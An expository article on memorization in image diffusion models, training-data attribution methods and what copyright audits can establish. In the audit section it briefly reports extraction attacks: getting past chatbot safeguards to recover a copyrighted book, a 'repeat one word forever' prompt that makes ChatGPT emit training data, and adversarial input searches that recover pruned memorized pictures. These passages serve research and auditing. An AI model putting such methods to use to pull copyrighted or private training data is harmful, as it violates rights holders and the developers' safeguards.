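Nearly all these accuracy figures depend on Webster's list of copying prompts. *MemBench* (Hong, Oh and Sung, 2024) examined the use of such lists to evaluate methods that prevent copying, rather than methods that detect it. The lists were small. The 325 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 led to only 111 different pictures, and the 210 prompts for version 2 led to 25. Some researchers had instead fine-tuned a model until it memorized a few chosen pictures, but a released model may not memorize in the same way. Earlier tests had also ignored image quality and the effect on ordinary prompts.

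Hong and colleagues built a larger collection, with 3,000 prompts and 151 pictures for version 1 and 1,500 prompts and 55 pictures for version 2. Their program replaces words in a prompt one at a time and favors changes that widen the gap. It then generates 100 images from each promising prompt and looks for a cluster of at least 20 similar ones. A reverse image search finds the source on the web, and a person checks the match.

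The collection is unsuitable for measuring how many copying prompts the gap misses, because the search looked for prompts with a large gap and would have passed over a prompt that copies with a small one. The collection also has about 20 prompts for every picture, so its 3,000 prompts aren't 3,000 independent tests.

Many prompts listed as copying do so only some of the time. In MemBench, 45% of the images from copying prompts had a similarity score above 0.5 with a stored picture. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that many prompts on the older list score low, especially the template prompts and those for Stable Diffusion 2.0. It keeps only prompts that score above 0.7. A detector that gives a low score to a prompt that copies only occasionally is counted as wrong, though it may be right about most seeds.

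Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, used the first-round gap to decide which prompts to treat with a method for preventing copying. They set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts. On 500 copying prompts, this selective treatment lowered the average similarity to the stored picture from 0.55 to 0.35, while treating every prompt lowered it to 0.21. They attribute the difference to copying prompts the detector missed.

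Even an accurate detector will raise many false alarms in ordinary use, where copying is rare. Suppose one prompt in a thousand leads to a copy, and a detector catches 94% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 prompts, it flags 94 that lead to copies and 999 that don't, so only about 9% of its alarms are right. That is acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check, but an alarm alone would be a poor basis for telling a user that a picture is a copy.

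### An overfitted model or narrow data

A large gap means the prompt largely determines the picture, but this also happens when a request has only one right answer. In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) distinguish this case from collapse using local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways a picture can change slightly and still be something the model would produce. A dog photograph can change in pose, coat, light and background, so its dimension is high. A carpet advertisement that varies in color but always shows the same room has a low dimension, and a picture that always comes back unchanged has a dimension of zero.

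The real data also have a dimension at each point. If the model's dimension is lower than the data's, the model has overfitted and failed to learn other possible pictures. If both are low, the data vary in few ways there, and the model has learned them correctly.

Ross and colleagues show both cases in a small experiment. They drew 100 training points from a two-dimensional distribution made up of a circle and a single point at its center. By chance, one point on the circle landed far from the others, and the trained model made near-exact copies of it. The estimated dimension there was near zero, but the true dimension is one, because a point can move along the circle. The model also copied the center point, which was correct because the data cannot vary there. The isolated point is a simple version of the lone accordion photograph, and the center is a simple version of the *Mona Lisa*.

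The split doesn't always show whether a request has one right answer, because Ross and colleagues count repeated items as narrow data. If a web crawl contains many copies of the same stock photograph, a model that keeps producing that photograph matches the crawl. Low dimension in both the model and the data can therefore mean that the request has one right answer, such as a famous painting, or only that one picture, such as a photo of a phone case, was repeated many times.

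Separating those two requires asking whether other pictures would satisfy the request. In a rough check for MemBench, Hong and colleagues entered the copying prompts into Google's image search and compared the results with the stored pictures. The average similarity was only 0.088, and the search results fitted the prompts better than Stable Diffusion's own images did. So for most of these prompts, plenty of other pictures would have been acceptable.

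Ross and colleagues recommend more data or a better-designed model for overfitting, and removing duplicates for repeated items. These remedies probably won't help much with a request that names one painting. Comparing the model's fit on training data with its fit on new data can expose overfitting but not narrow data, because a model that has learned narrow data correctly fits both equally well.

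This diagnosis is not yet possible for large models. Ross and colleagues could estimate both dimensions on CIFAR-10, where exact copies mostly came from narrow data and partial copies from overfitting. For Stable Diffusion, they could estimate only the model's dimension, because they knew of no method for estimating the data's dimension that works on images of that size. They compared 86 exactly copied training pictures with about 4,250 others. The copied pictures had lower dimensions, though the two groups overlapped somewhat, and the gap separated them most clearly. Unlike the gap, the dimension can flag a stored picture without its caption.

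Simple pictures cause some of the overlap, because a plain background varies little whether or not the model has copied it. Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (2026) explain this for a single pixel in *JaRS*. A network that has stored a pixel's value returns that value for any noisy input, so changing the input pixel has no effect on the output. On a blank wall of $N$ pixels, the network averages all of them, so changing one input pixel changes the output by only $1/N$ as much. If the wall is large, that is close to zero, and the two cases look almost the same.

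*Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) deals with this by subtracting a second map, taken from an empty prompt or an earlier stage of training. Mahajan and colleagues instead brighten all the input pixels together. On the blank wall, the output brightens by the full amount, because $N$ effects of $1/N$ add up to one. In a stored region, the output still doesn't change.

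On template copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4, this map matched the copied region with a score of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The single-pixel map scored 0.59, and the version with an empty prompt scored 0.90. The complete procedure takes about 0.7 seconds, while generating the image takes 1.8 seconds. But these maps show where the output doesn't depend on its noisy input, and that can happen without copying. For example, the face-enlarging networks that Kim and Lee studied returned the same new face for every seed, and the maps would probably mark that face as stored.

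### Four prompts

Thousands of different pictures match "a dog", so the prompt should produce varied new dogs and a small gap. Tests on similar prompts support this. Somepalli and colleagues found no exact copies in 100,000 images made from one-word class labels, and Wen and colleagues measured a small gap for a prompt about a Bernese mountain dog lying in the snow. The prediction for "a dog" itself is inferred from these results. The fine-tuning test with "table" suggests that it would fail if the training data repeated one picture hundreds of times with the caption "a dog".

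A product mock-up phrase such as "Floral iPhone Case" should produce a stock photograph with a new pattern on it. Yarkoni and colleagues confirmed this for that phrase and many others, though a single seed may not return a template. Joo and colleagues ran 48 known template prompts through DeepFloyd IF with three seeds each, and 56 of the 144 images (39%) matched a template. Since template copies have smaller gaps than exact copies, a map of the copied region should be more useful than a single score for the prompt. Removing duplicates may not solve the problem, since Hong and colleagues often found more than 100 pictures on the web with the same layout in different colors.

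Predictions about scans of rare diseases, the purest case of sparse coverage, are entirely inference. The web crawl behind Stable Diffusion reportedly contains private medical photographs, so it could plausibly include a single matching scan. A web-scale model would see that scan only a few times in training and would probably produce a generic scan with features of more common conditions. Copying is a greater risk in a small model that a hospital trains for a long time on a few scans per diagnosis. Such a model resembles those of Gu and colleagues, in which five images per label were enough for nearly all outputs to be copies. A diagnosis's only scan would resemble the isolated point on the circle, and the model might reproduce it for every seed.

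A prompt that names a painting should reproduce it on nearly every try, with a large gap, and Stable Diffusion does reproduce Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* when the prompt names it. This isn't a collapse, because the request has one right answer. The model still copied the painting when Wen and colleagues deleted the artist's name and the word "Great", but not when they changed "Wave" to "Swell" and "Kanagawa" to "Tokyo". Blocking a name may not be enough to prevent copying. Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan" to stop users from recreating a famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl, but according to Wen and colleagues, the model could still recreate it without the word.

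## What changes when training data are removed

An output can look exactly like a training picture without depending on that file. If a stock photograph occurs 900 times in the training data, deleting one copy will hardly affect a model's ability to reproduce it. A resemblance test, which attributes an output to the training item it looks or reads most like, can't show whether the output depended on that item. To find out, researchers remove the item, retrain the model and generate again from the same noise.

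### Retraining without one item

Statisticians have long used this leave-one-out test, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces to work by Cook and Weisberg in 1982. For a model that makes predictions, the influence of a training item is the change in error on a test case when the model is trained without that item. For a generator, we can compare the outputs directly. Let $y$ be the output of a model trained on all the data, and let $y_{-i}$ be the output of a model trained without item $i$, starting from the same noise. The influence of item $i$ on $y$ is the distance $\|y - y_{-i}\|$.

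Comparing pictures made with and without some of the training data only makes sense if models trained on similar data turn the same noise into similar pictures, and they usually do. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, deleted a random 40% of the training images, retrained from scratch and got very similar pictures from the same seeds. This also shows that most individual images have little effect on most outputs.

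The difficulty is that testing every item in a dataset of $n$ items takes $n + 1$ training runs. If one run takes two days, testing 50,000 images one after another takes about 270 years.

The starting parameters and the order of the data also vary randomly between training runs, so two models trained on identical data will differ a little, which can hide the effect of removing one item. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore define influence as a change in the distribution of models that training might produce. In one small example, removing a data point barely moved the average prediction but made the retrained models' predictions vary much more.

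Researchers can reduce this randomness by sharing the starting parameters and data order between runs, and by averaging over many runs. To measure the effect of just 50 examples on a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) trained 51 models for each of 50 seeds, or 2,550 in total.

### Switching off the networks that saw an image

In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT describe a way to remove training images from a model without retraining it. They built image generators out of 22 or 24 separate diffusion networks, each trained on about half of the data. At each step of generation, every network estimates the noise in the picture, and the program uses the average. To remove an image, Dai and Gifford switch off every network trained on it and generate again from the same noise. The removal is exact because none of the remaining networks trained on the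 image.

The data must be divided so that switching off the networks trained on one image doesn't remove any other image. Suppose there are four networks and each image is used to train two of them. There are six ways to choose two networks out of four, so six images can each have a different pair. Image A goes to networks 1 and 2, image B to 1 and 3, and so on. Removing A leaves networks 3 and 4, and each of the other five images went to at least one of these.

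The same argument works for any number of networks. If every image goes to the same number of networks, and no two images go to the same set, then no image's set can contain another's. With 22 networks and each image in 11 of them, there are 705,432 possible sets, so 22 training runs can replace hundreds of thousands.

Dai and Gifford use "data source" to mean whatever they remove at one time. For 16 of the 23 generators in their 2024 preprint, a source was a single image. For the other seven, it was every photograph of one celebrity or every work by one artist.

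The ensembles made pictures of roughly the same quality as single networks trained on the same data, though they tended to be worse with small training sets and better with large ones. On 256 handwritten digits, for example, the ensemble scored 6.2 and the single network 4.5 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. On 8,192 digits, the ensemble scored 2.0 and the single network 3.7.

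Even with exact removal, the removed images could still have influenced some of the generators. These generators worked on images compressed by a component of Stable Diffusion, which had already trained on a vast number of pictures, possibly including some of the same ones. Dai and Gifford therefore trained their own compressor on separate portraits and used it for two of the generators.

A more serious problem is that switching off half of the networks can change a picture for reasons unrelated to the missing image. Dai and Gifford (2023) tested an earlier version of the method in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, training seven networks on seven kinds of handwritten digit. Removing all examples of the digit in the output turned the output into a different digit 93% of the time, but removing another digit also did this 43% of the time. They could not say how much of the 43%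 was real influence and how much came from having only four networks left. The method may therefore overstate influence, so a finding of no influence is more convincing than a finding of some.

"When Underspecified Prompts Collapse onto a Single Training Example" checks its switching-off method against real retraining on a set of 384 digits and a set of 384 pictures of clothing. For each set, one model was trained on all the images and 384 models were each trained with one image missing. The paper then tests, for 1,024 generated digits, whether the eight training images that looked most like the output included any of the eight whose removal changed it most. They did for 272 digits with the switching-off method and 283 with real retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. This is reassuring but indirect evidence, because the two methods could agree with resemblance to the same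 degree while picking out different images.

### The counterfactual radius

For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford removed every source in turn and recorded how far the picture moved. The largest of these distances is the counterfactual radius:

$$r(y) = \max_{s}\; \|y - y_{-s}\|.$$

Here $s$ runs over all the data sources. A large radius means that removing at least one source would change the picture a lot. If the radius is zero, removing any one source would leave the picture the same, and Dai and Gifford call such a picture unattributable.

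A radius of exactly zero is likely only when pixels can't change by small amounts. To look for one, researchers trained a generator on handwritten digits in pure black and white, after deleting duplicates, and 14 of 3,731 generated digits (0.4%) had a radius of zero. To save computation, they had grouped the 59,984 training digits into 190 sources, which made a zero radius harder to get because each removal took out about 316 digits. But each network saw only about a tenth of the data, which made it easier because removing a source meant switching off about 2 of the 20 networks instead of half of them.

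For ordinary pictures, the radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law across the 23 generators, which were trained on between 256 and 162,770 images. Extending this trend to 100 million images gives a radius of about 7 for a 256 by 256 pixel color picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a typical change of about 4 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, which most people would not notice.

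The trend was very clear in pixel-by-pixel distance. It was weaker in four measures designed to reflect what a picture shows, and the decline was statistically significant for only two of them (p = 0.06 and 0.14 for the others). There were also few generated pictures for the largest sets of single images, with only six for each generator trained on 50,000 small photographs.

In August 2026 the two researchers published a larger study of 24 generators in *Nature Communications*. They call the shrinking radius attribution decay. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), the decay was statistically significant whether similarity was measured pixel by pixel or by meaning. It also appeared in generators that took text prompts or class labels, and when the number of passes through the data was fixed.

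Even when they removed the same fraction of the data at every dataset size, the radius still shrank as the dataset grew, so the decay does not simply reflect one image being a smaller share of a larger dataset.

The most important check was to train 1,282 separate models the ordinary way, with no networks to switch off, and the decay appeared there too. Without this check, agreement among the networks could explain much of the result. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that networks trained on enough data produce nearly the same picture even when they share no training images, so switching off half of them would change very little, whether or not any one image mattered. But the 1,282 models were trained only on small sets of handwritten digits, so the check doesn't cover the larger datasets.

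### When the closest match isn't the cause

Dai and Gifford also tested whether resemblance predicts the effect of removal. For each generated picture, they removed the source of the training image that looked most like it. With small training sets, this usually changed the picture more than removing other sources did. With large ones, it had little more effect than removing a random source. One generator trained on 8,192 digits produced digits very close to a training example, but removing that example made no visible difference.

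Paul Melcher, in an article for the trade site Kaptur, describes two examples from the 2026 study. A generator trained on 1,336 artworks made a picture whose closest match was a fifteenth-century painting linked to Robert Campin, and removing everything by Campin changed the picture substantially. In a generator trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match was by Thomas Jones, and removing all his work left the picture essentially the same. The study also found that the rate at which the closest match was not the real cause approached 100% as the training sets grew.

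These results concern ordinary outputs, most of which are new pictures, so they do not show that an exact copy is unrelated to its original. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* (2026) goes further, concluding that an output can look exactly like an artist's work and stay the same when that work is removed from the training data. This can happen only if something in the remaining data still shows the work, such as another copy, because otherwise the model would have no information about what to reproduce.

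Kaptur makes this objection, noting that reproductions, crops and descriptions of a famous work survive in any large dataset. Removing an artist's entire output doesn't solve the problem if other people have copied it. Dai told Yavuz (*'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, 2026) that a generator could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if traces of the painting remained in other images.

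The preprint also says that its analysis doesn't cover removing several sources at once. An output may depend on a group of images even if it doesn't depend on any one of them.

The other main objection is that the largest training set had only 162,770 images, while commercial generators train on around a billion. If the trend continues, single images will matter even less in those models. But a power law fitted to small datasets is a weak basis for a prediction so far outside their range, and because it describes averages, it can miss rare cases such as copies. According to Kaptur, Dai and Gifford themselves note that commercial models still produce near-copies at a rate of about one in a million.

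### Why copies hide one another

Dai and Gifford conjecture that the decay comes from redundancy. If many training images carry the same information, the model can learn it from the others when one is missing, so an individual image matters only when the data are sparse. If this is right, removing duplicates, which reduces copying, could also make the remaining images easier to identify as causes of the model's outputs.

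Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance*, analyze an extreme case of redundancy mathematically. They assume that the data fall into groups of interchangeable items, and that a model learns as much from one item in a group as from all of them. If a group has at least two members, removing any one of them doesn't change the model's error, so every member has a leave-one-out influence of exactly zero. Removing the whole group increases the error by some amount, $\rho$.

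The Shapley value, another way of assigning influence, avoids this result. It averages an item's contribution over every order in which the items could be added one at a time. In Bai and Zhi's model, only the first item added from a group contributes, so each of the group's $m$ members gets $\rho/m$. These shares are small when the group is large, but they add up to the group's full contribution, $\rho$.

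Real near-duplicates aren't perfectly interchangeable. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of a set of question-and-answer records. The set contained 1,000 unique pairs, plus 100 questions that each came with five versions of the answer, differing by a single token. For each record, the researchers measured self-influence, the difference in average loss between the models that had trained on it and those that hadn't. They also asked each question and scored the overlap between the model's answer and the real one from 0 to 1.

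| Type of record | Self-influence | Overlap with the real answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.410 | 0.070 |
| With near-duplicates | 0.495 | 0.363 |

In the leave-one-out test, records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique records, but the models reproduced them about five times as well. The experiment used only five versions of each answer, and each model's training data included half of them on average. With hundreds of copies, the influence of one record should be close to zero.

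Measuring each record's effect on the others reveals the duplicates. For unique records, the most influential training record had about nine times as much influence as the next one. For records with near-duplicates, the ratio was only 1.3, because the other versions of the answer had nearly as much influence. Meeus and colleagues used the same ratio to find natural near-duplicates in CIFAR-10.

### Influence and the effective count

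The optimal denoiser shows how the number of copies and the number of distinct items affect influence. At high noise, it predicts a weighted average of the records that match the prompt. Let record $i$ have weight $u_i$, let $m$ be the average of all the matching records, and let $m_{-i}$ be the average when record $i$ is missing. Then

$$m_{-i} - m = u_i\,(m_{-i} - x_i).$$

Removing a record moves the prediction by the record's weight times its distance from the average of the rest. If a thousand different pictures match, each has a weight of 0.001, so removing one barely changes the prediction. If only one record matches, it has nearly all the weight, and removing it replaces the whole prediction.

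If 900 of the thousand records are copies of one picture, removing a single copy moves the prediction by about 0.0001 times the distance between that picture and the average of the other hundred. Removing all 900 moves it by 0.9 times that distance, or about 9,000 times as far. These calculations don't depend on the total number of images in the dataset.

This suggests that the combined influence of an item and its copies depends on the effective count for the prompt, not on the size of the whole dataset. That is an inference, because Dai and Gifford's preprint varied the size of the whole training set but not the number of distinct images that matched a request. Their 2026 result for text prompts doesn't settle the question either, since the radius could decline in general and still be large for a few prompts.

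The experiments by Gu and colleagues offer some support. A network trained on 50,000 images never copied them, but usually did when each image had its own label. If someone removed one of the labeled images and retrained the network, it would have no other image for that label, so its output for the label would almost certainly change, even though the dataset is large by the standards of these tests.

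Dai and Gifford's method might understate this effect. Half of their networks aren't trained on a given image, so they can't have memorized it, and the average of all the networks may not reproduce it. A single network trained on all the data could reproduce an isolated image that the ensemble does not.

### Four requests and three tests

The table shows the predicted results of applying a resemblance test and two kinds of removal to four requests. No single experiment covers all of these predictions, and each assumes that the model has already returned the output in the second column.

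| Request | Output | Closest training item | After removing one record | After removing all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A man repairing an accordion", with one matching photograph | Copy of the photograph | The photograph | Different picture | Different picture |
| "A phone case", with one stock photograph repeated 900 times | Copy of the photograph | The photograph | Same picture | Different picture |
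| "A dog", with thousands of different photographs | New dog | Some similar dog | Almost the same picture | Almost the same picture |
| "The *Mona Lisa*" | The painting | The painting | Same picture | Depends on what else shows the painting |

The accordion photograph is the only case where the training record that most resembles the output is also the one whose removal would change it. The photograph has no copies in the training data, so a model trained without it would have to construct the scene from pictures of men, accordions and workshops. Removing the closest match also usually changed the outputs of the small generators in Dai and Gifford's study.

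A leave-one-out test can mislead most in the phone case. If a perfectly fitted model returns the stock photograph on 90% of tries, it will still return it on 89.99% after one of the 900 files is removed. Almost every seed gives the same picture as before, so the counterfactual radius is close to zero. By Dai and Gifford's definition, the output would be nearly unattributable, although it is a verbatim copy. The output's dependence on these files shows only when all 900 are removed.

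It is hard to be sure of finding every copy, because the files may differ in size, cropping or printed design. If fifty of the 900 files remain, they would still make up a third of the records that match the prompt. The model could then keep returning the photograph on many tries, and someone might wrongly conclude that the photograph wasn't the source.

The resemblance test is misleading for the dog. Some training photograph will always be the closest match, but the model learned what dogs look like from thousands of photographs. The decay results fit this case best, and Serrà and colleagues' random deletion of 40% of the data also supports it.

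Removing a single file has the same kind of effect for the *Mona Lisa* as for the phone case. Removing every faithful reproduction would probably change the output, but perhaps not by much, since parodies, posters and photographs of tourists in front of the painting would remain. Neither removal can show that the request has only one right answer.

### Estimating influence without removing anything

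For large models, full removal tests are too expensive, so researchers estimate the result. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang introduced to machine learning in 2017, estimate how far a model's parameters would move if one item had slightly less weight in training. Two quantities determine this. One is the gradient of the item's loss, $\nabla \ell_i$, which describes how the item pulls on the parameters. The other is the curvature of the total training loss, a matrix $H$ that describes how strongly the whole dataset holds the parameters in place. For $N$ training items, the estimated change in any quantity $f$ after removing item $i$ is

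$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i .$$

Here $f$ could be the model's loss on a generated picture. The formula assumes that removing the data changes the model only slightly and that the model had already minimized its training loss. Neither assumption is quite true of a large neural network, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that the formula can also be justified, under other assumptions, as an approximation for long training runs.

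For a network with 100 million parameters, $H$ has $10^{16}$ entries, far too many to store. TRAK avoids this problem by compressing each gradient with a random projection, which reduces millions of numbers to a few thousand and roughly preserves the relations between gradients. D-TRAK and the diffusion attribution score (DAS) adapt this method to diffusion models.

Repeated items also make influence harder to estimate, because people usually estimate a group's influence by adding up the influences of its members. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this sum ignores interactions between items. Their correction adds a term for every pair of items. For $k$ identical items, the ordinary sum is $k$ times the influence of one, while the correction grows with $k^2$, so it matters most for large groups of copies. They retrained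 small predictive models without various groups of items, and in all six tests the corrected estimates ranked the groups more accurately than the ordinary sum. They didn't run this retraining test on image generators.

Dai and Gifford's own shortcut estimates how a picture would change if each network were gradually turned down, without generating the picture again. In the test on 384 digits, the images it selected overlapped with the most similar-looking ones 838 times out of 1,024, compared with 272 for exact removal. An approximation that finds images resembling the output doesn't necessarily predict the effect of removing them, though the resemblance may make it seem convincing.

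Serrà and colleagues, who work at Sony, start from the generated picture. They copy the model and train the copy to do badly on that picture, while also training it on the original data so that it doesn't forget everything else. They stop when the copy's loss on the picture is nearly as high as an untrained network's. Then they look for the training images on which the copy has become worse. If $L_1$ is the original model's loss on a training image and $L_2$ the copy's, the score for that image is the average over 100 draws of noise of

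$$\frac{L_2 - L_1}{L_1 + L_2}.$$

Both models receive the same noise each time. When Serrà and colleagues used different noise for the two models, the method's accuracy fell by 19%, because the loss varies so much with the noise. The approach assumes that when a model forgets the output, it also gets worse at the images that contributed to it. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, not proof of causation.

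To test the method, the 2% of training images it ranked highest for each of 20 generated pictures were removed, which could add up to 40% of the data. The model was then retrained from scratch and used to generate the pictures again from the same seeds. The whole procedure was repeated six times. The table gives the average AUC, which here is the probability that a picture changes more after this removal than after a random one.

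| Method | CIFAR-10, no prompt | ArtBench, labeled by style | COCO, with captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony's unlearning method | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
| Resemblance, measured with CLIP | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| Resemblance, measured with DINO | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.720 |

The unlearning method did best on all three datasets, but its lead was small on the captioned photographs, the dataset closest to how people use image generators. There, simple resemblance did about as well as D-TRAK and DAS, and took seconds per picture instead of more than an hour and a half. This is consistent with the error rates that Dai and Gifford found for resemblance, because Serrà and colleagues removed about a thousand images for each picture on the first two datasets, and a thousand similar images can matter as a group even if the closest one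 has almost no effect.

For the same reason, these scores don't show whether any method can find the one item behind a copied output. The unlearning method would probably do reasonably well on a repeated photograph, because a model that forgets the photograph should get worse on all 900 copies at once. The copies would then all rank near the top, and removing the top 2% would delete them together. Serrà and colleagues didn't test this, and their datasets contain few images that occur hundreds of times.

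## What an audit can establish

An auditor is anyone who tries to establish which training data shaped an output. Auditors rarely have the data and computers to retrain a model. Most can only enter prompts and look at the results. Some also have the model's parameters, and a few get the developer's records through a court order.

An audit may try to establish whether an item was in the training data, whether the model can still reproduce it, or whether a particular output depended on it. The answers can differ for the same picture. For example, if a stock photograph appears 900 times in the training data and the model reproduces it when prompted, that output did not depend on any single copy.

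### Prompting the model

An auditor needs only an account to prompt a model, and a close copy can be strong evidence that the item was in the training data. The auditor must first confirm that the copy came from the model's parameters. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining regurgitation* that some chatbots fetch documents from the web and insert them into the prompt, so they can repeat an article they never trained on. The broadcaster CNN has sued the AI search company Perplexity over more than 17,000 works, and its complaint describes a browser assistant that reproduced the text of an article behind a paywall.

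Coincidence is easier to rule out for a photograph or a long passage than for a stock phrase. A vague prompt also makes it easier, because the prompt supplies little of the information in the output. The original must be older than the model, since some of the pictures now on the web were made by image generators. The auditor also needs to match the output to an original, because getting the same output repeatedly doesn't show that it was copied. Kim and Lee's networks returned the same new face for every seed.

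If a request has one right answer, a copy still shows that the model learned the work, but not which file it learned it from. A model could have learned the *Mona Lisa*, for example, from any of thousands of files.

A failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Carlini and colleagues' search of Stable Diffusion recovered about 0.03% of the duplicated pictures it targeted. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that one such picture was in the training data, and runs the same search without finding it. The search would have failed 99.97% of the time even if the picture was there, so the probability only drops to 49.99%. If the search returns the picture, and there was a one-in-a-million chance of that happening if the model had not been trained on it, the probability rises to about 99.7%. The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, but a smaller one would raise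 the probability further.

Chatbots add another difficulty, because their developers train them to refuse some requests. Rijo describes a January 2026 study in which Stanford researchers tried to extract whole books from four commercial models:

| Model | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 attempts to get around its safeguards |
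| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No need to get around safeguards, $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | About 4% | 5,179 attempts |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue at chapter boundaries. It may have stored less of the book than the other models, or it may just be better at refusing, and prompting alone can't distinguish these explanations.

An auditor can find copies of training data without looking for a particular item. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while it stopped behaving like a chatbot and emitted training data at 150 times the normal rate. The auditor can't choose which data comes out, so this is a poor way to check for a particular photograph or article.

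### Pictures that survive pruning

Auditors who have the parameters can search much more thoroughly. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) used this access in *Finding Dori* to test two methods, NeMo and Wanda, for making Stable Diffusion forget memorized pictures. Both methods delete (prune) the parameters that respond most strongly to a prompt that triggers copying.

The researchers took 500 such prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The pruned models no longer produced most of the exact copies that these prompts had triggered. The researchers then adjusted the list of numbers that represents each prompt inside the model to lower the model's error on the stored picture. They did this for up to 50 steps, with fresh noise at each step so that the result would work for any seed. The final numbers need not correspond to any words a user could type.

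They counted a picture as still memorized if at least one of ten generated images had a similarity score above 0.7 with it.

| Model and pictures | Copied with the ordinary prompt | Copied with the adjusted input |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, memorized pictures | 98% | Not applicable |
| After NeMo, memorized pictures | 20% | 99% |
| After Wanda, memorized pictures | 0% | 72% |
| Original model, pictures not memorized | 0% | 0% |

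The last row matters most. The search uses the picture itself, so the adjusted numbers could be supplying the picture to the model, as in Cowen's example of the toothpick. They do carry some information about it, since the typical similarity for pictures that weren't memorized rose from 0.17 to 0.48. But none of those pictures crossed the threshold, so the copies of the memorized ones must have come largely from the model's parameters.

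Kowalczuk and colleagues also tried UnlearnDiffAtk, an existing attack designed to bring back concepts that developers had removed from a model. It failed to recover the pictures. An auditor who used only that attack would have wrongly concluded that the pictures were gone.

Pruning failed because the model doesn't store a picture in one place. Very different inputs produced the same picture through different activity in the network, and the two pruning methods selected inconsistent sets of parameters for the same picture. The researchers had more success fine-tuning the whole model, repeatedly searching for inputs that still triggered a copy and training the model not to respond to them.

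This kind of search requires both the model's parameters and the candidate picture, so it can only test pictures already suspected of being memorized. The researchers used one model from 2022 because no other model had a public list of prompts that reproduce memorized pictures. All the memorized pictures were already known from ordinary prompts. The experiment therefore shows that a picture can remain in a model after its usual prompt stops working, but not how many memorized pictures have no known prompt.

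### Searching the training data

Of these tools, only a search of the training data directly shows how many copies of an item it contained and what captions they had. An auditor needs this information to distinguish an isolated example from a repeated one, since both can produce the same output on every try.

For text, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace in 2025, which finds long passages in an answer from one of the institute's open OLMo models that occur word for word in the training data. Anyone can use it, because the institute publishes the data. A match shows that the passage was in the data, but not that the model relied on it, and the tool misses paraphrases and translations. Image searches have similar gaps. For example, some templates survived the removal of duplicates from Stable Diffusion's data.

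Outsiders can't run this kind of audit on most commercial models, though the developers can, at least in principle. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, *The New York Times* and other publishers asked a judge to sanction OpenAI for deleting ChatGPT conversation logs. They also accused it of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their articles. These are one side's allegations, but they show how much an outside auditor depends on what the developer discloses.

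### Membership tests

A membership test checks whether a model's error on an item is lower than it would be if the model had never trained on the item. The auditor needs either the model's parameters or a service that reports its probabilities, along with similar items that were certainly not in the training data. Books published after the model's training ended are a good comparison for older books.

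These tests work best on pictures that are already easy to extract, where they are least needed. Even the ordinary training loss picked out Ma and colleagues' copied pictures, which were of this kind. In a web-scale model, a picture that appeared only once in the training data probably leaves too faint a trace for a reliable result, because the gap that Kaiser and Kollmann measured shrinks as the dataset grows.

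Testing many items together gives stronger evidence. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles with a test that wrongly flags 1% of articles that weren't in the training data. If none of them were, the test should flag about 100. If it flags 300, some of the articles were almost certainly in the data, but as many as a third of the flags could be wrong, and the publisher can't tell which. This assumes that the 1% rate was measured on comparison texts similar to the articles. If news prose is easier to predict than those texts, the test will flag too many articles.

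A positive result also can't show that the developer took the photographer's own file, because a model trained on a copy of the photograph will usually have a low error on the original as well.

### Removal tests and records

In practice, only the developer can run a proper removal test, because it requires training the model. The test is the only tool here that directly checks whether an output depended on an item, provided that the auditor removes every copy.

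Keeping records before training takes much less work and is more useful for most questions. A good record would list a digital fingerprint for each file, its source, its caption, the number of near-duplicates and how many times the model trained on it. An auditor could then look up whether an item was isolated or repeated. But the record wouldn't show whether the model memorized the item, and someone would have to check that the record was complete. Links alone are a weak record. LAION distributes links and captions instead of pictures, and Di and colleagues found that two pictures they needed were no longer online.

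| Tool | Access needed | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An account | The model learned the item, once coincidence and web search are ruled out | Very little |
| Adjusted inputs, as in *Finding Dori* | The parameters and the candidate picture | The model still stores the picture | More than prompting, but only for that search method |
| Search of the training data | The data | The item was there, and how often | The item was absent, if the search can recognize altered copies |
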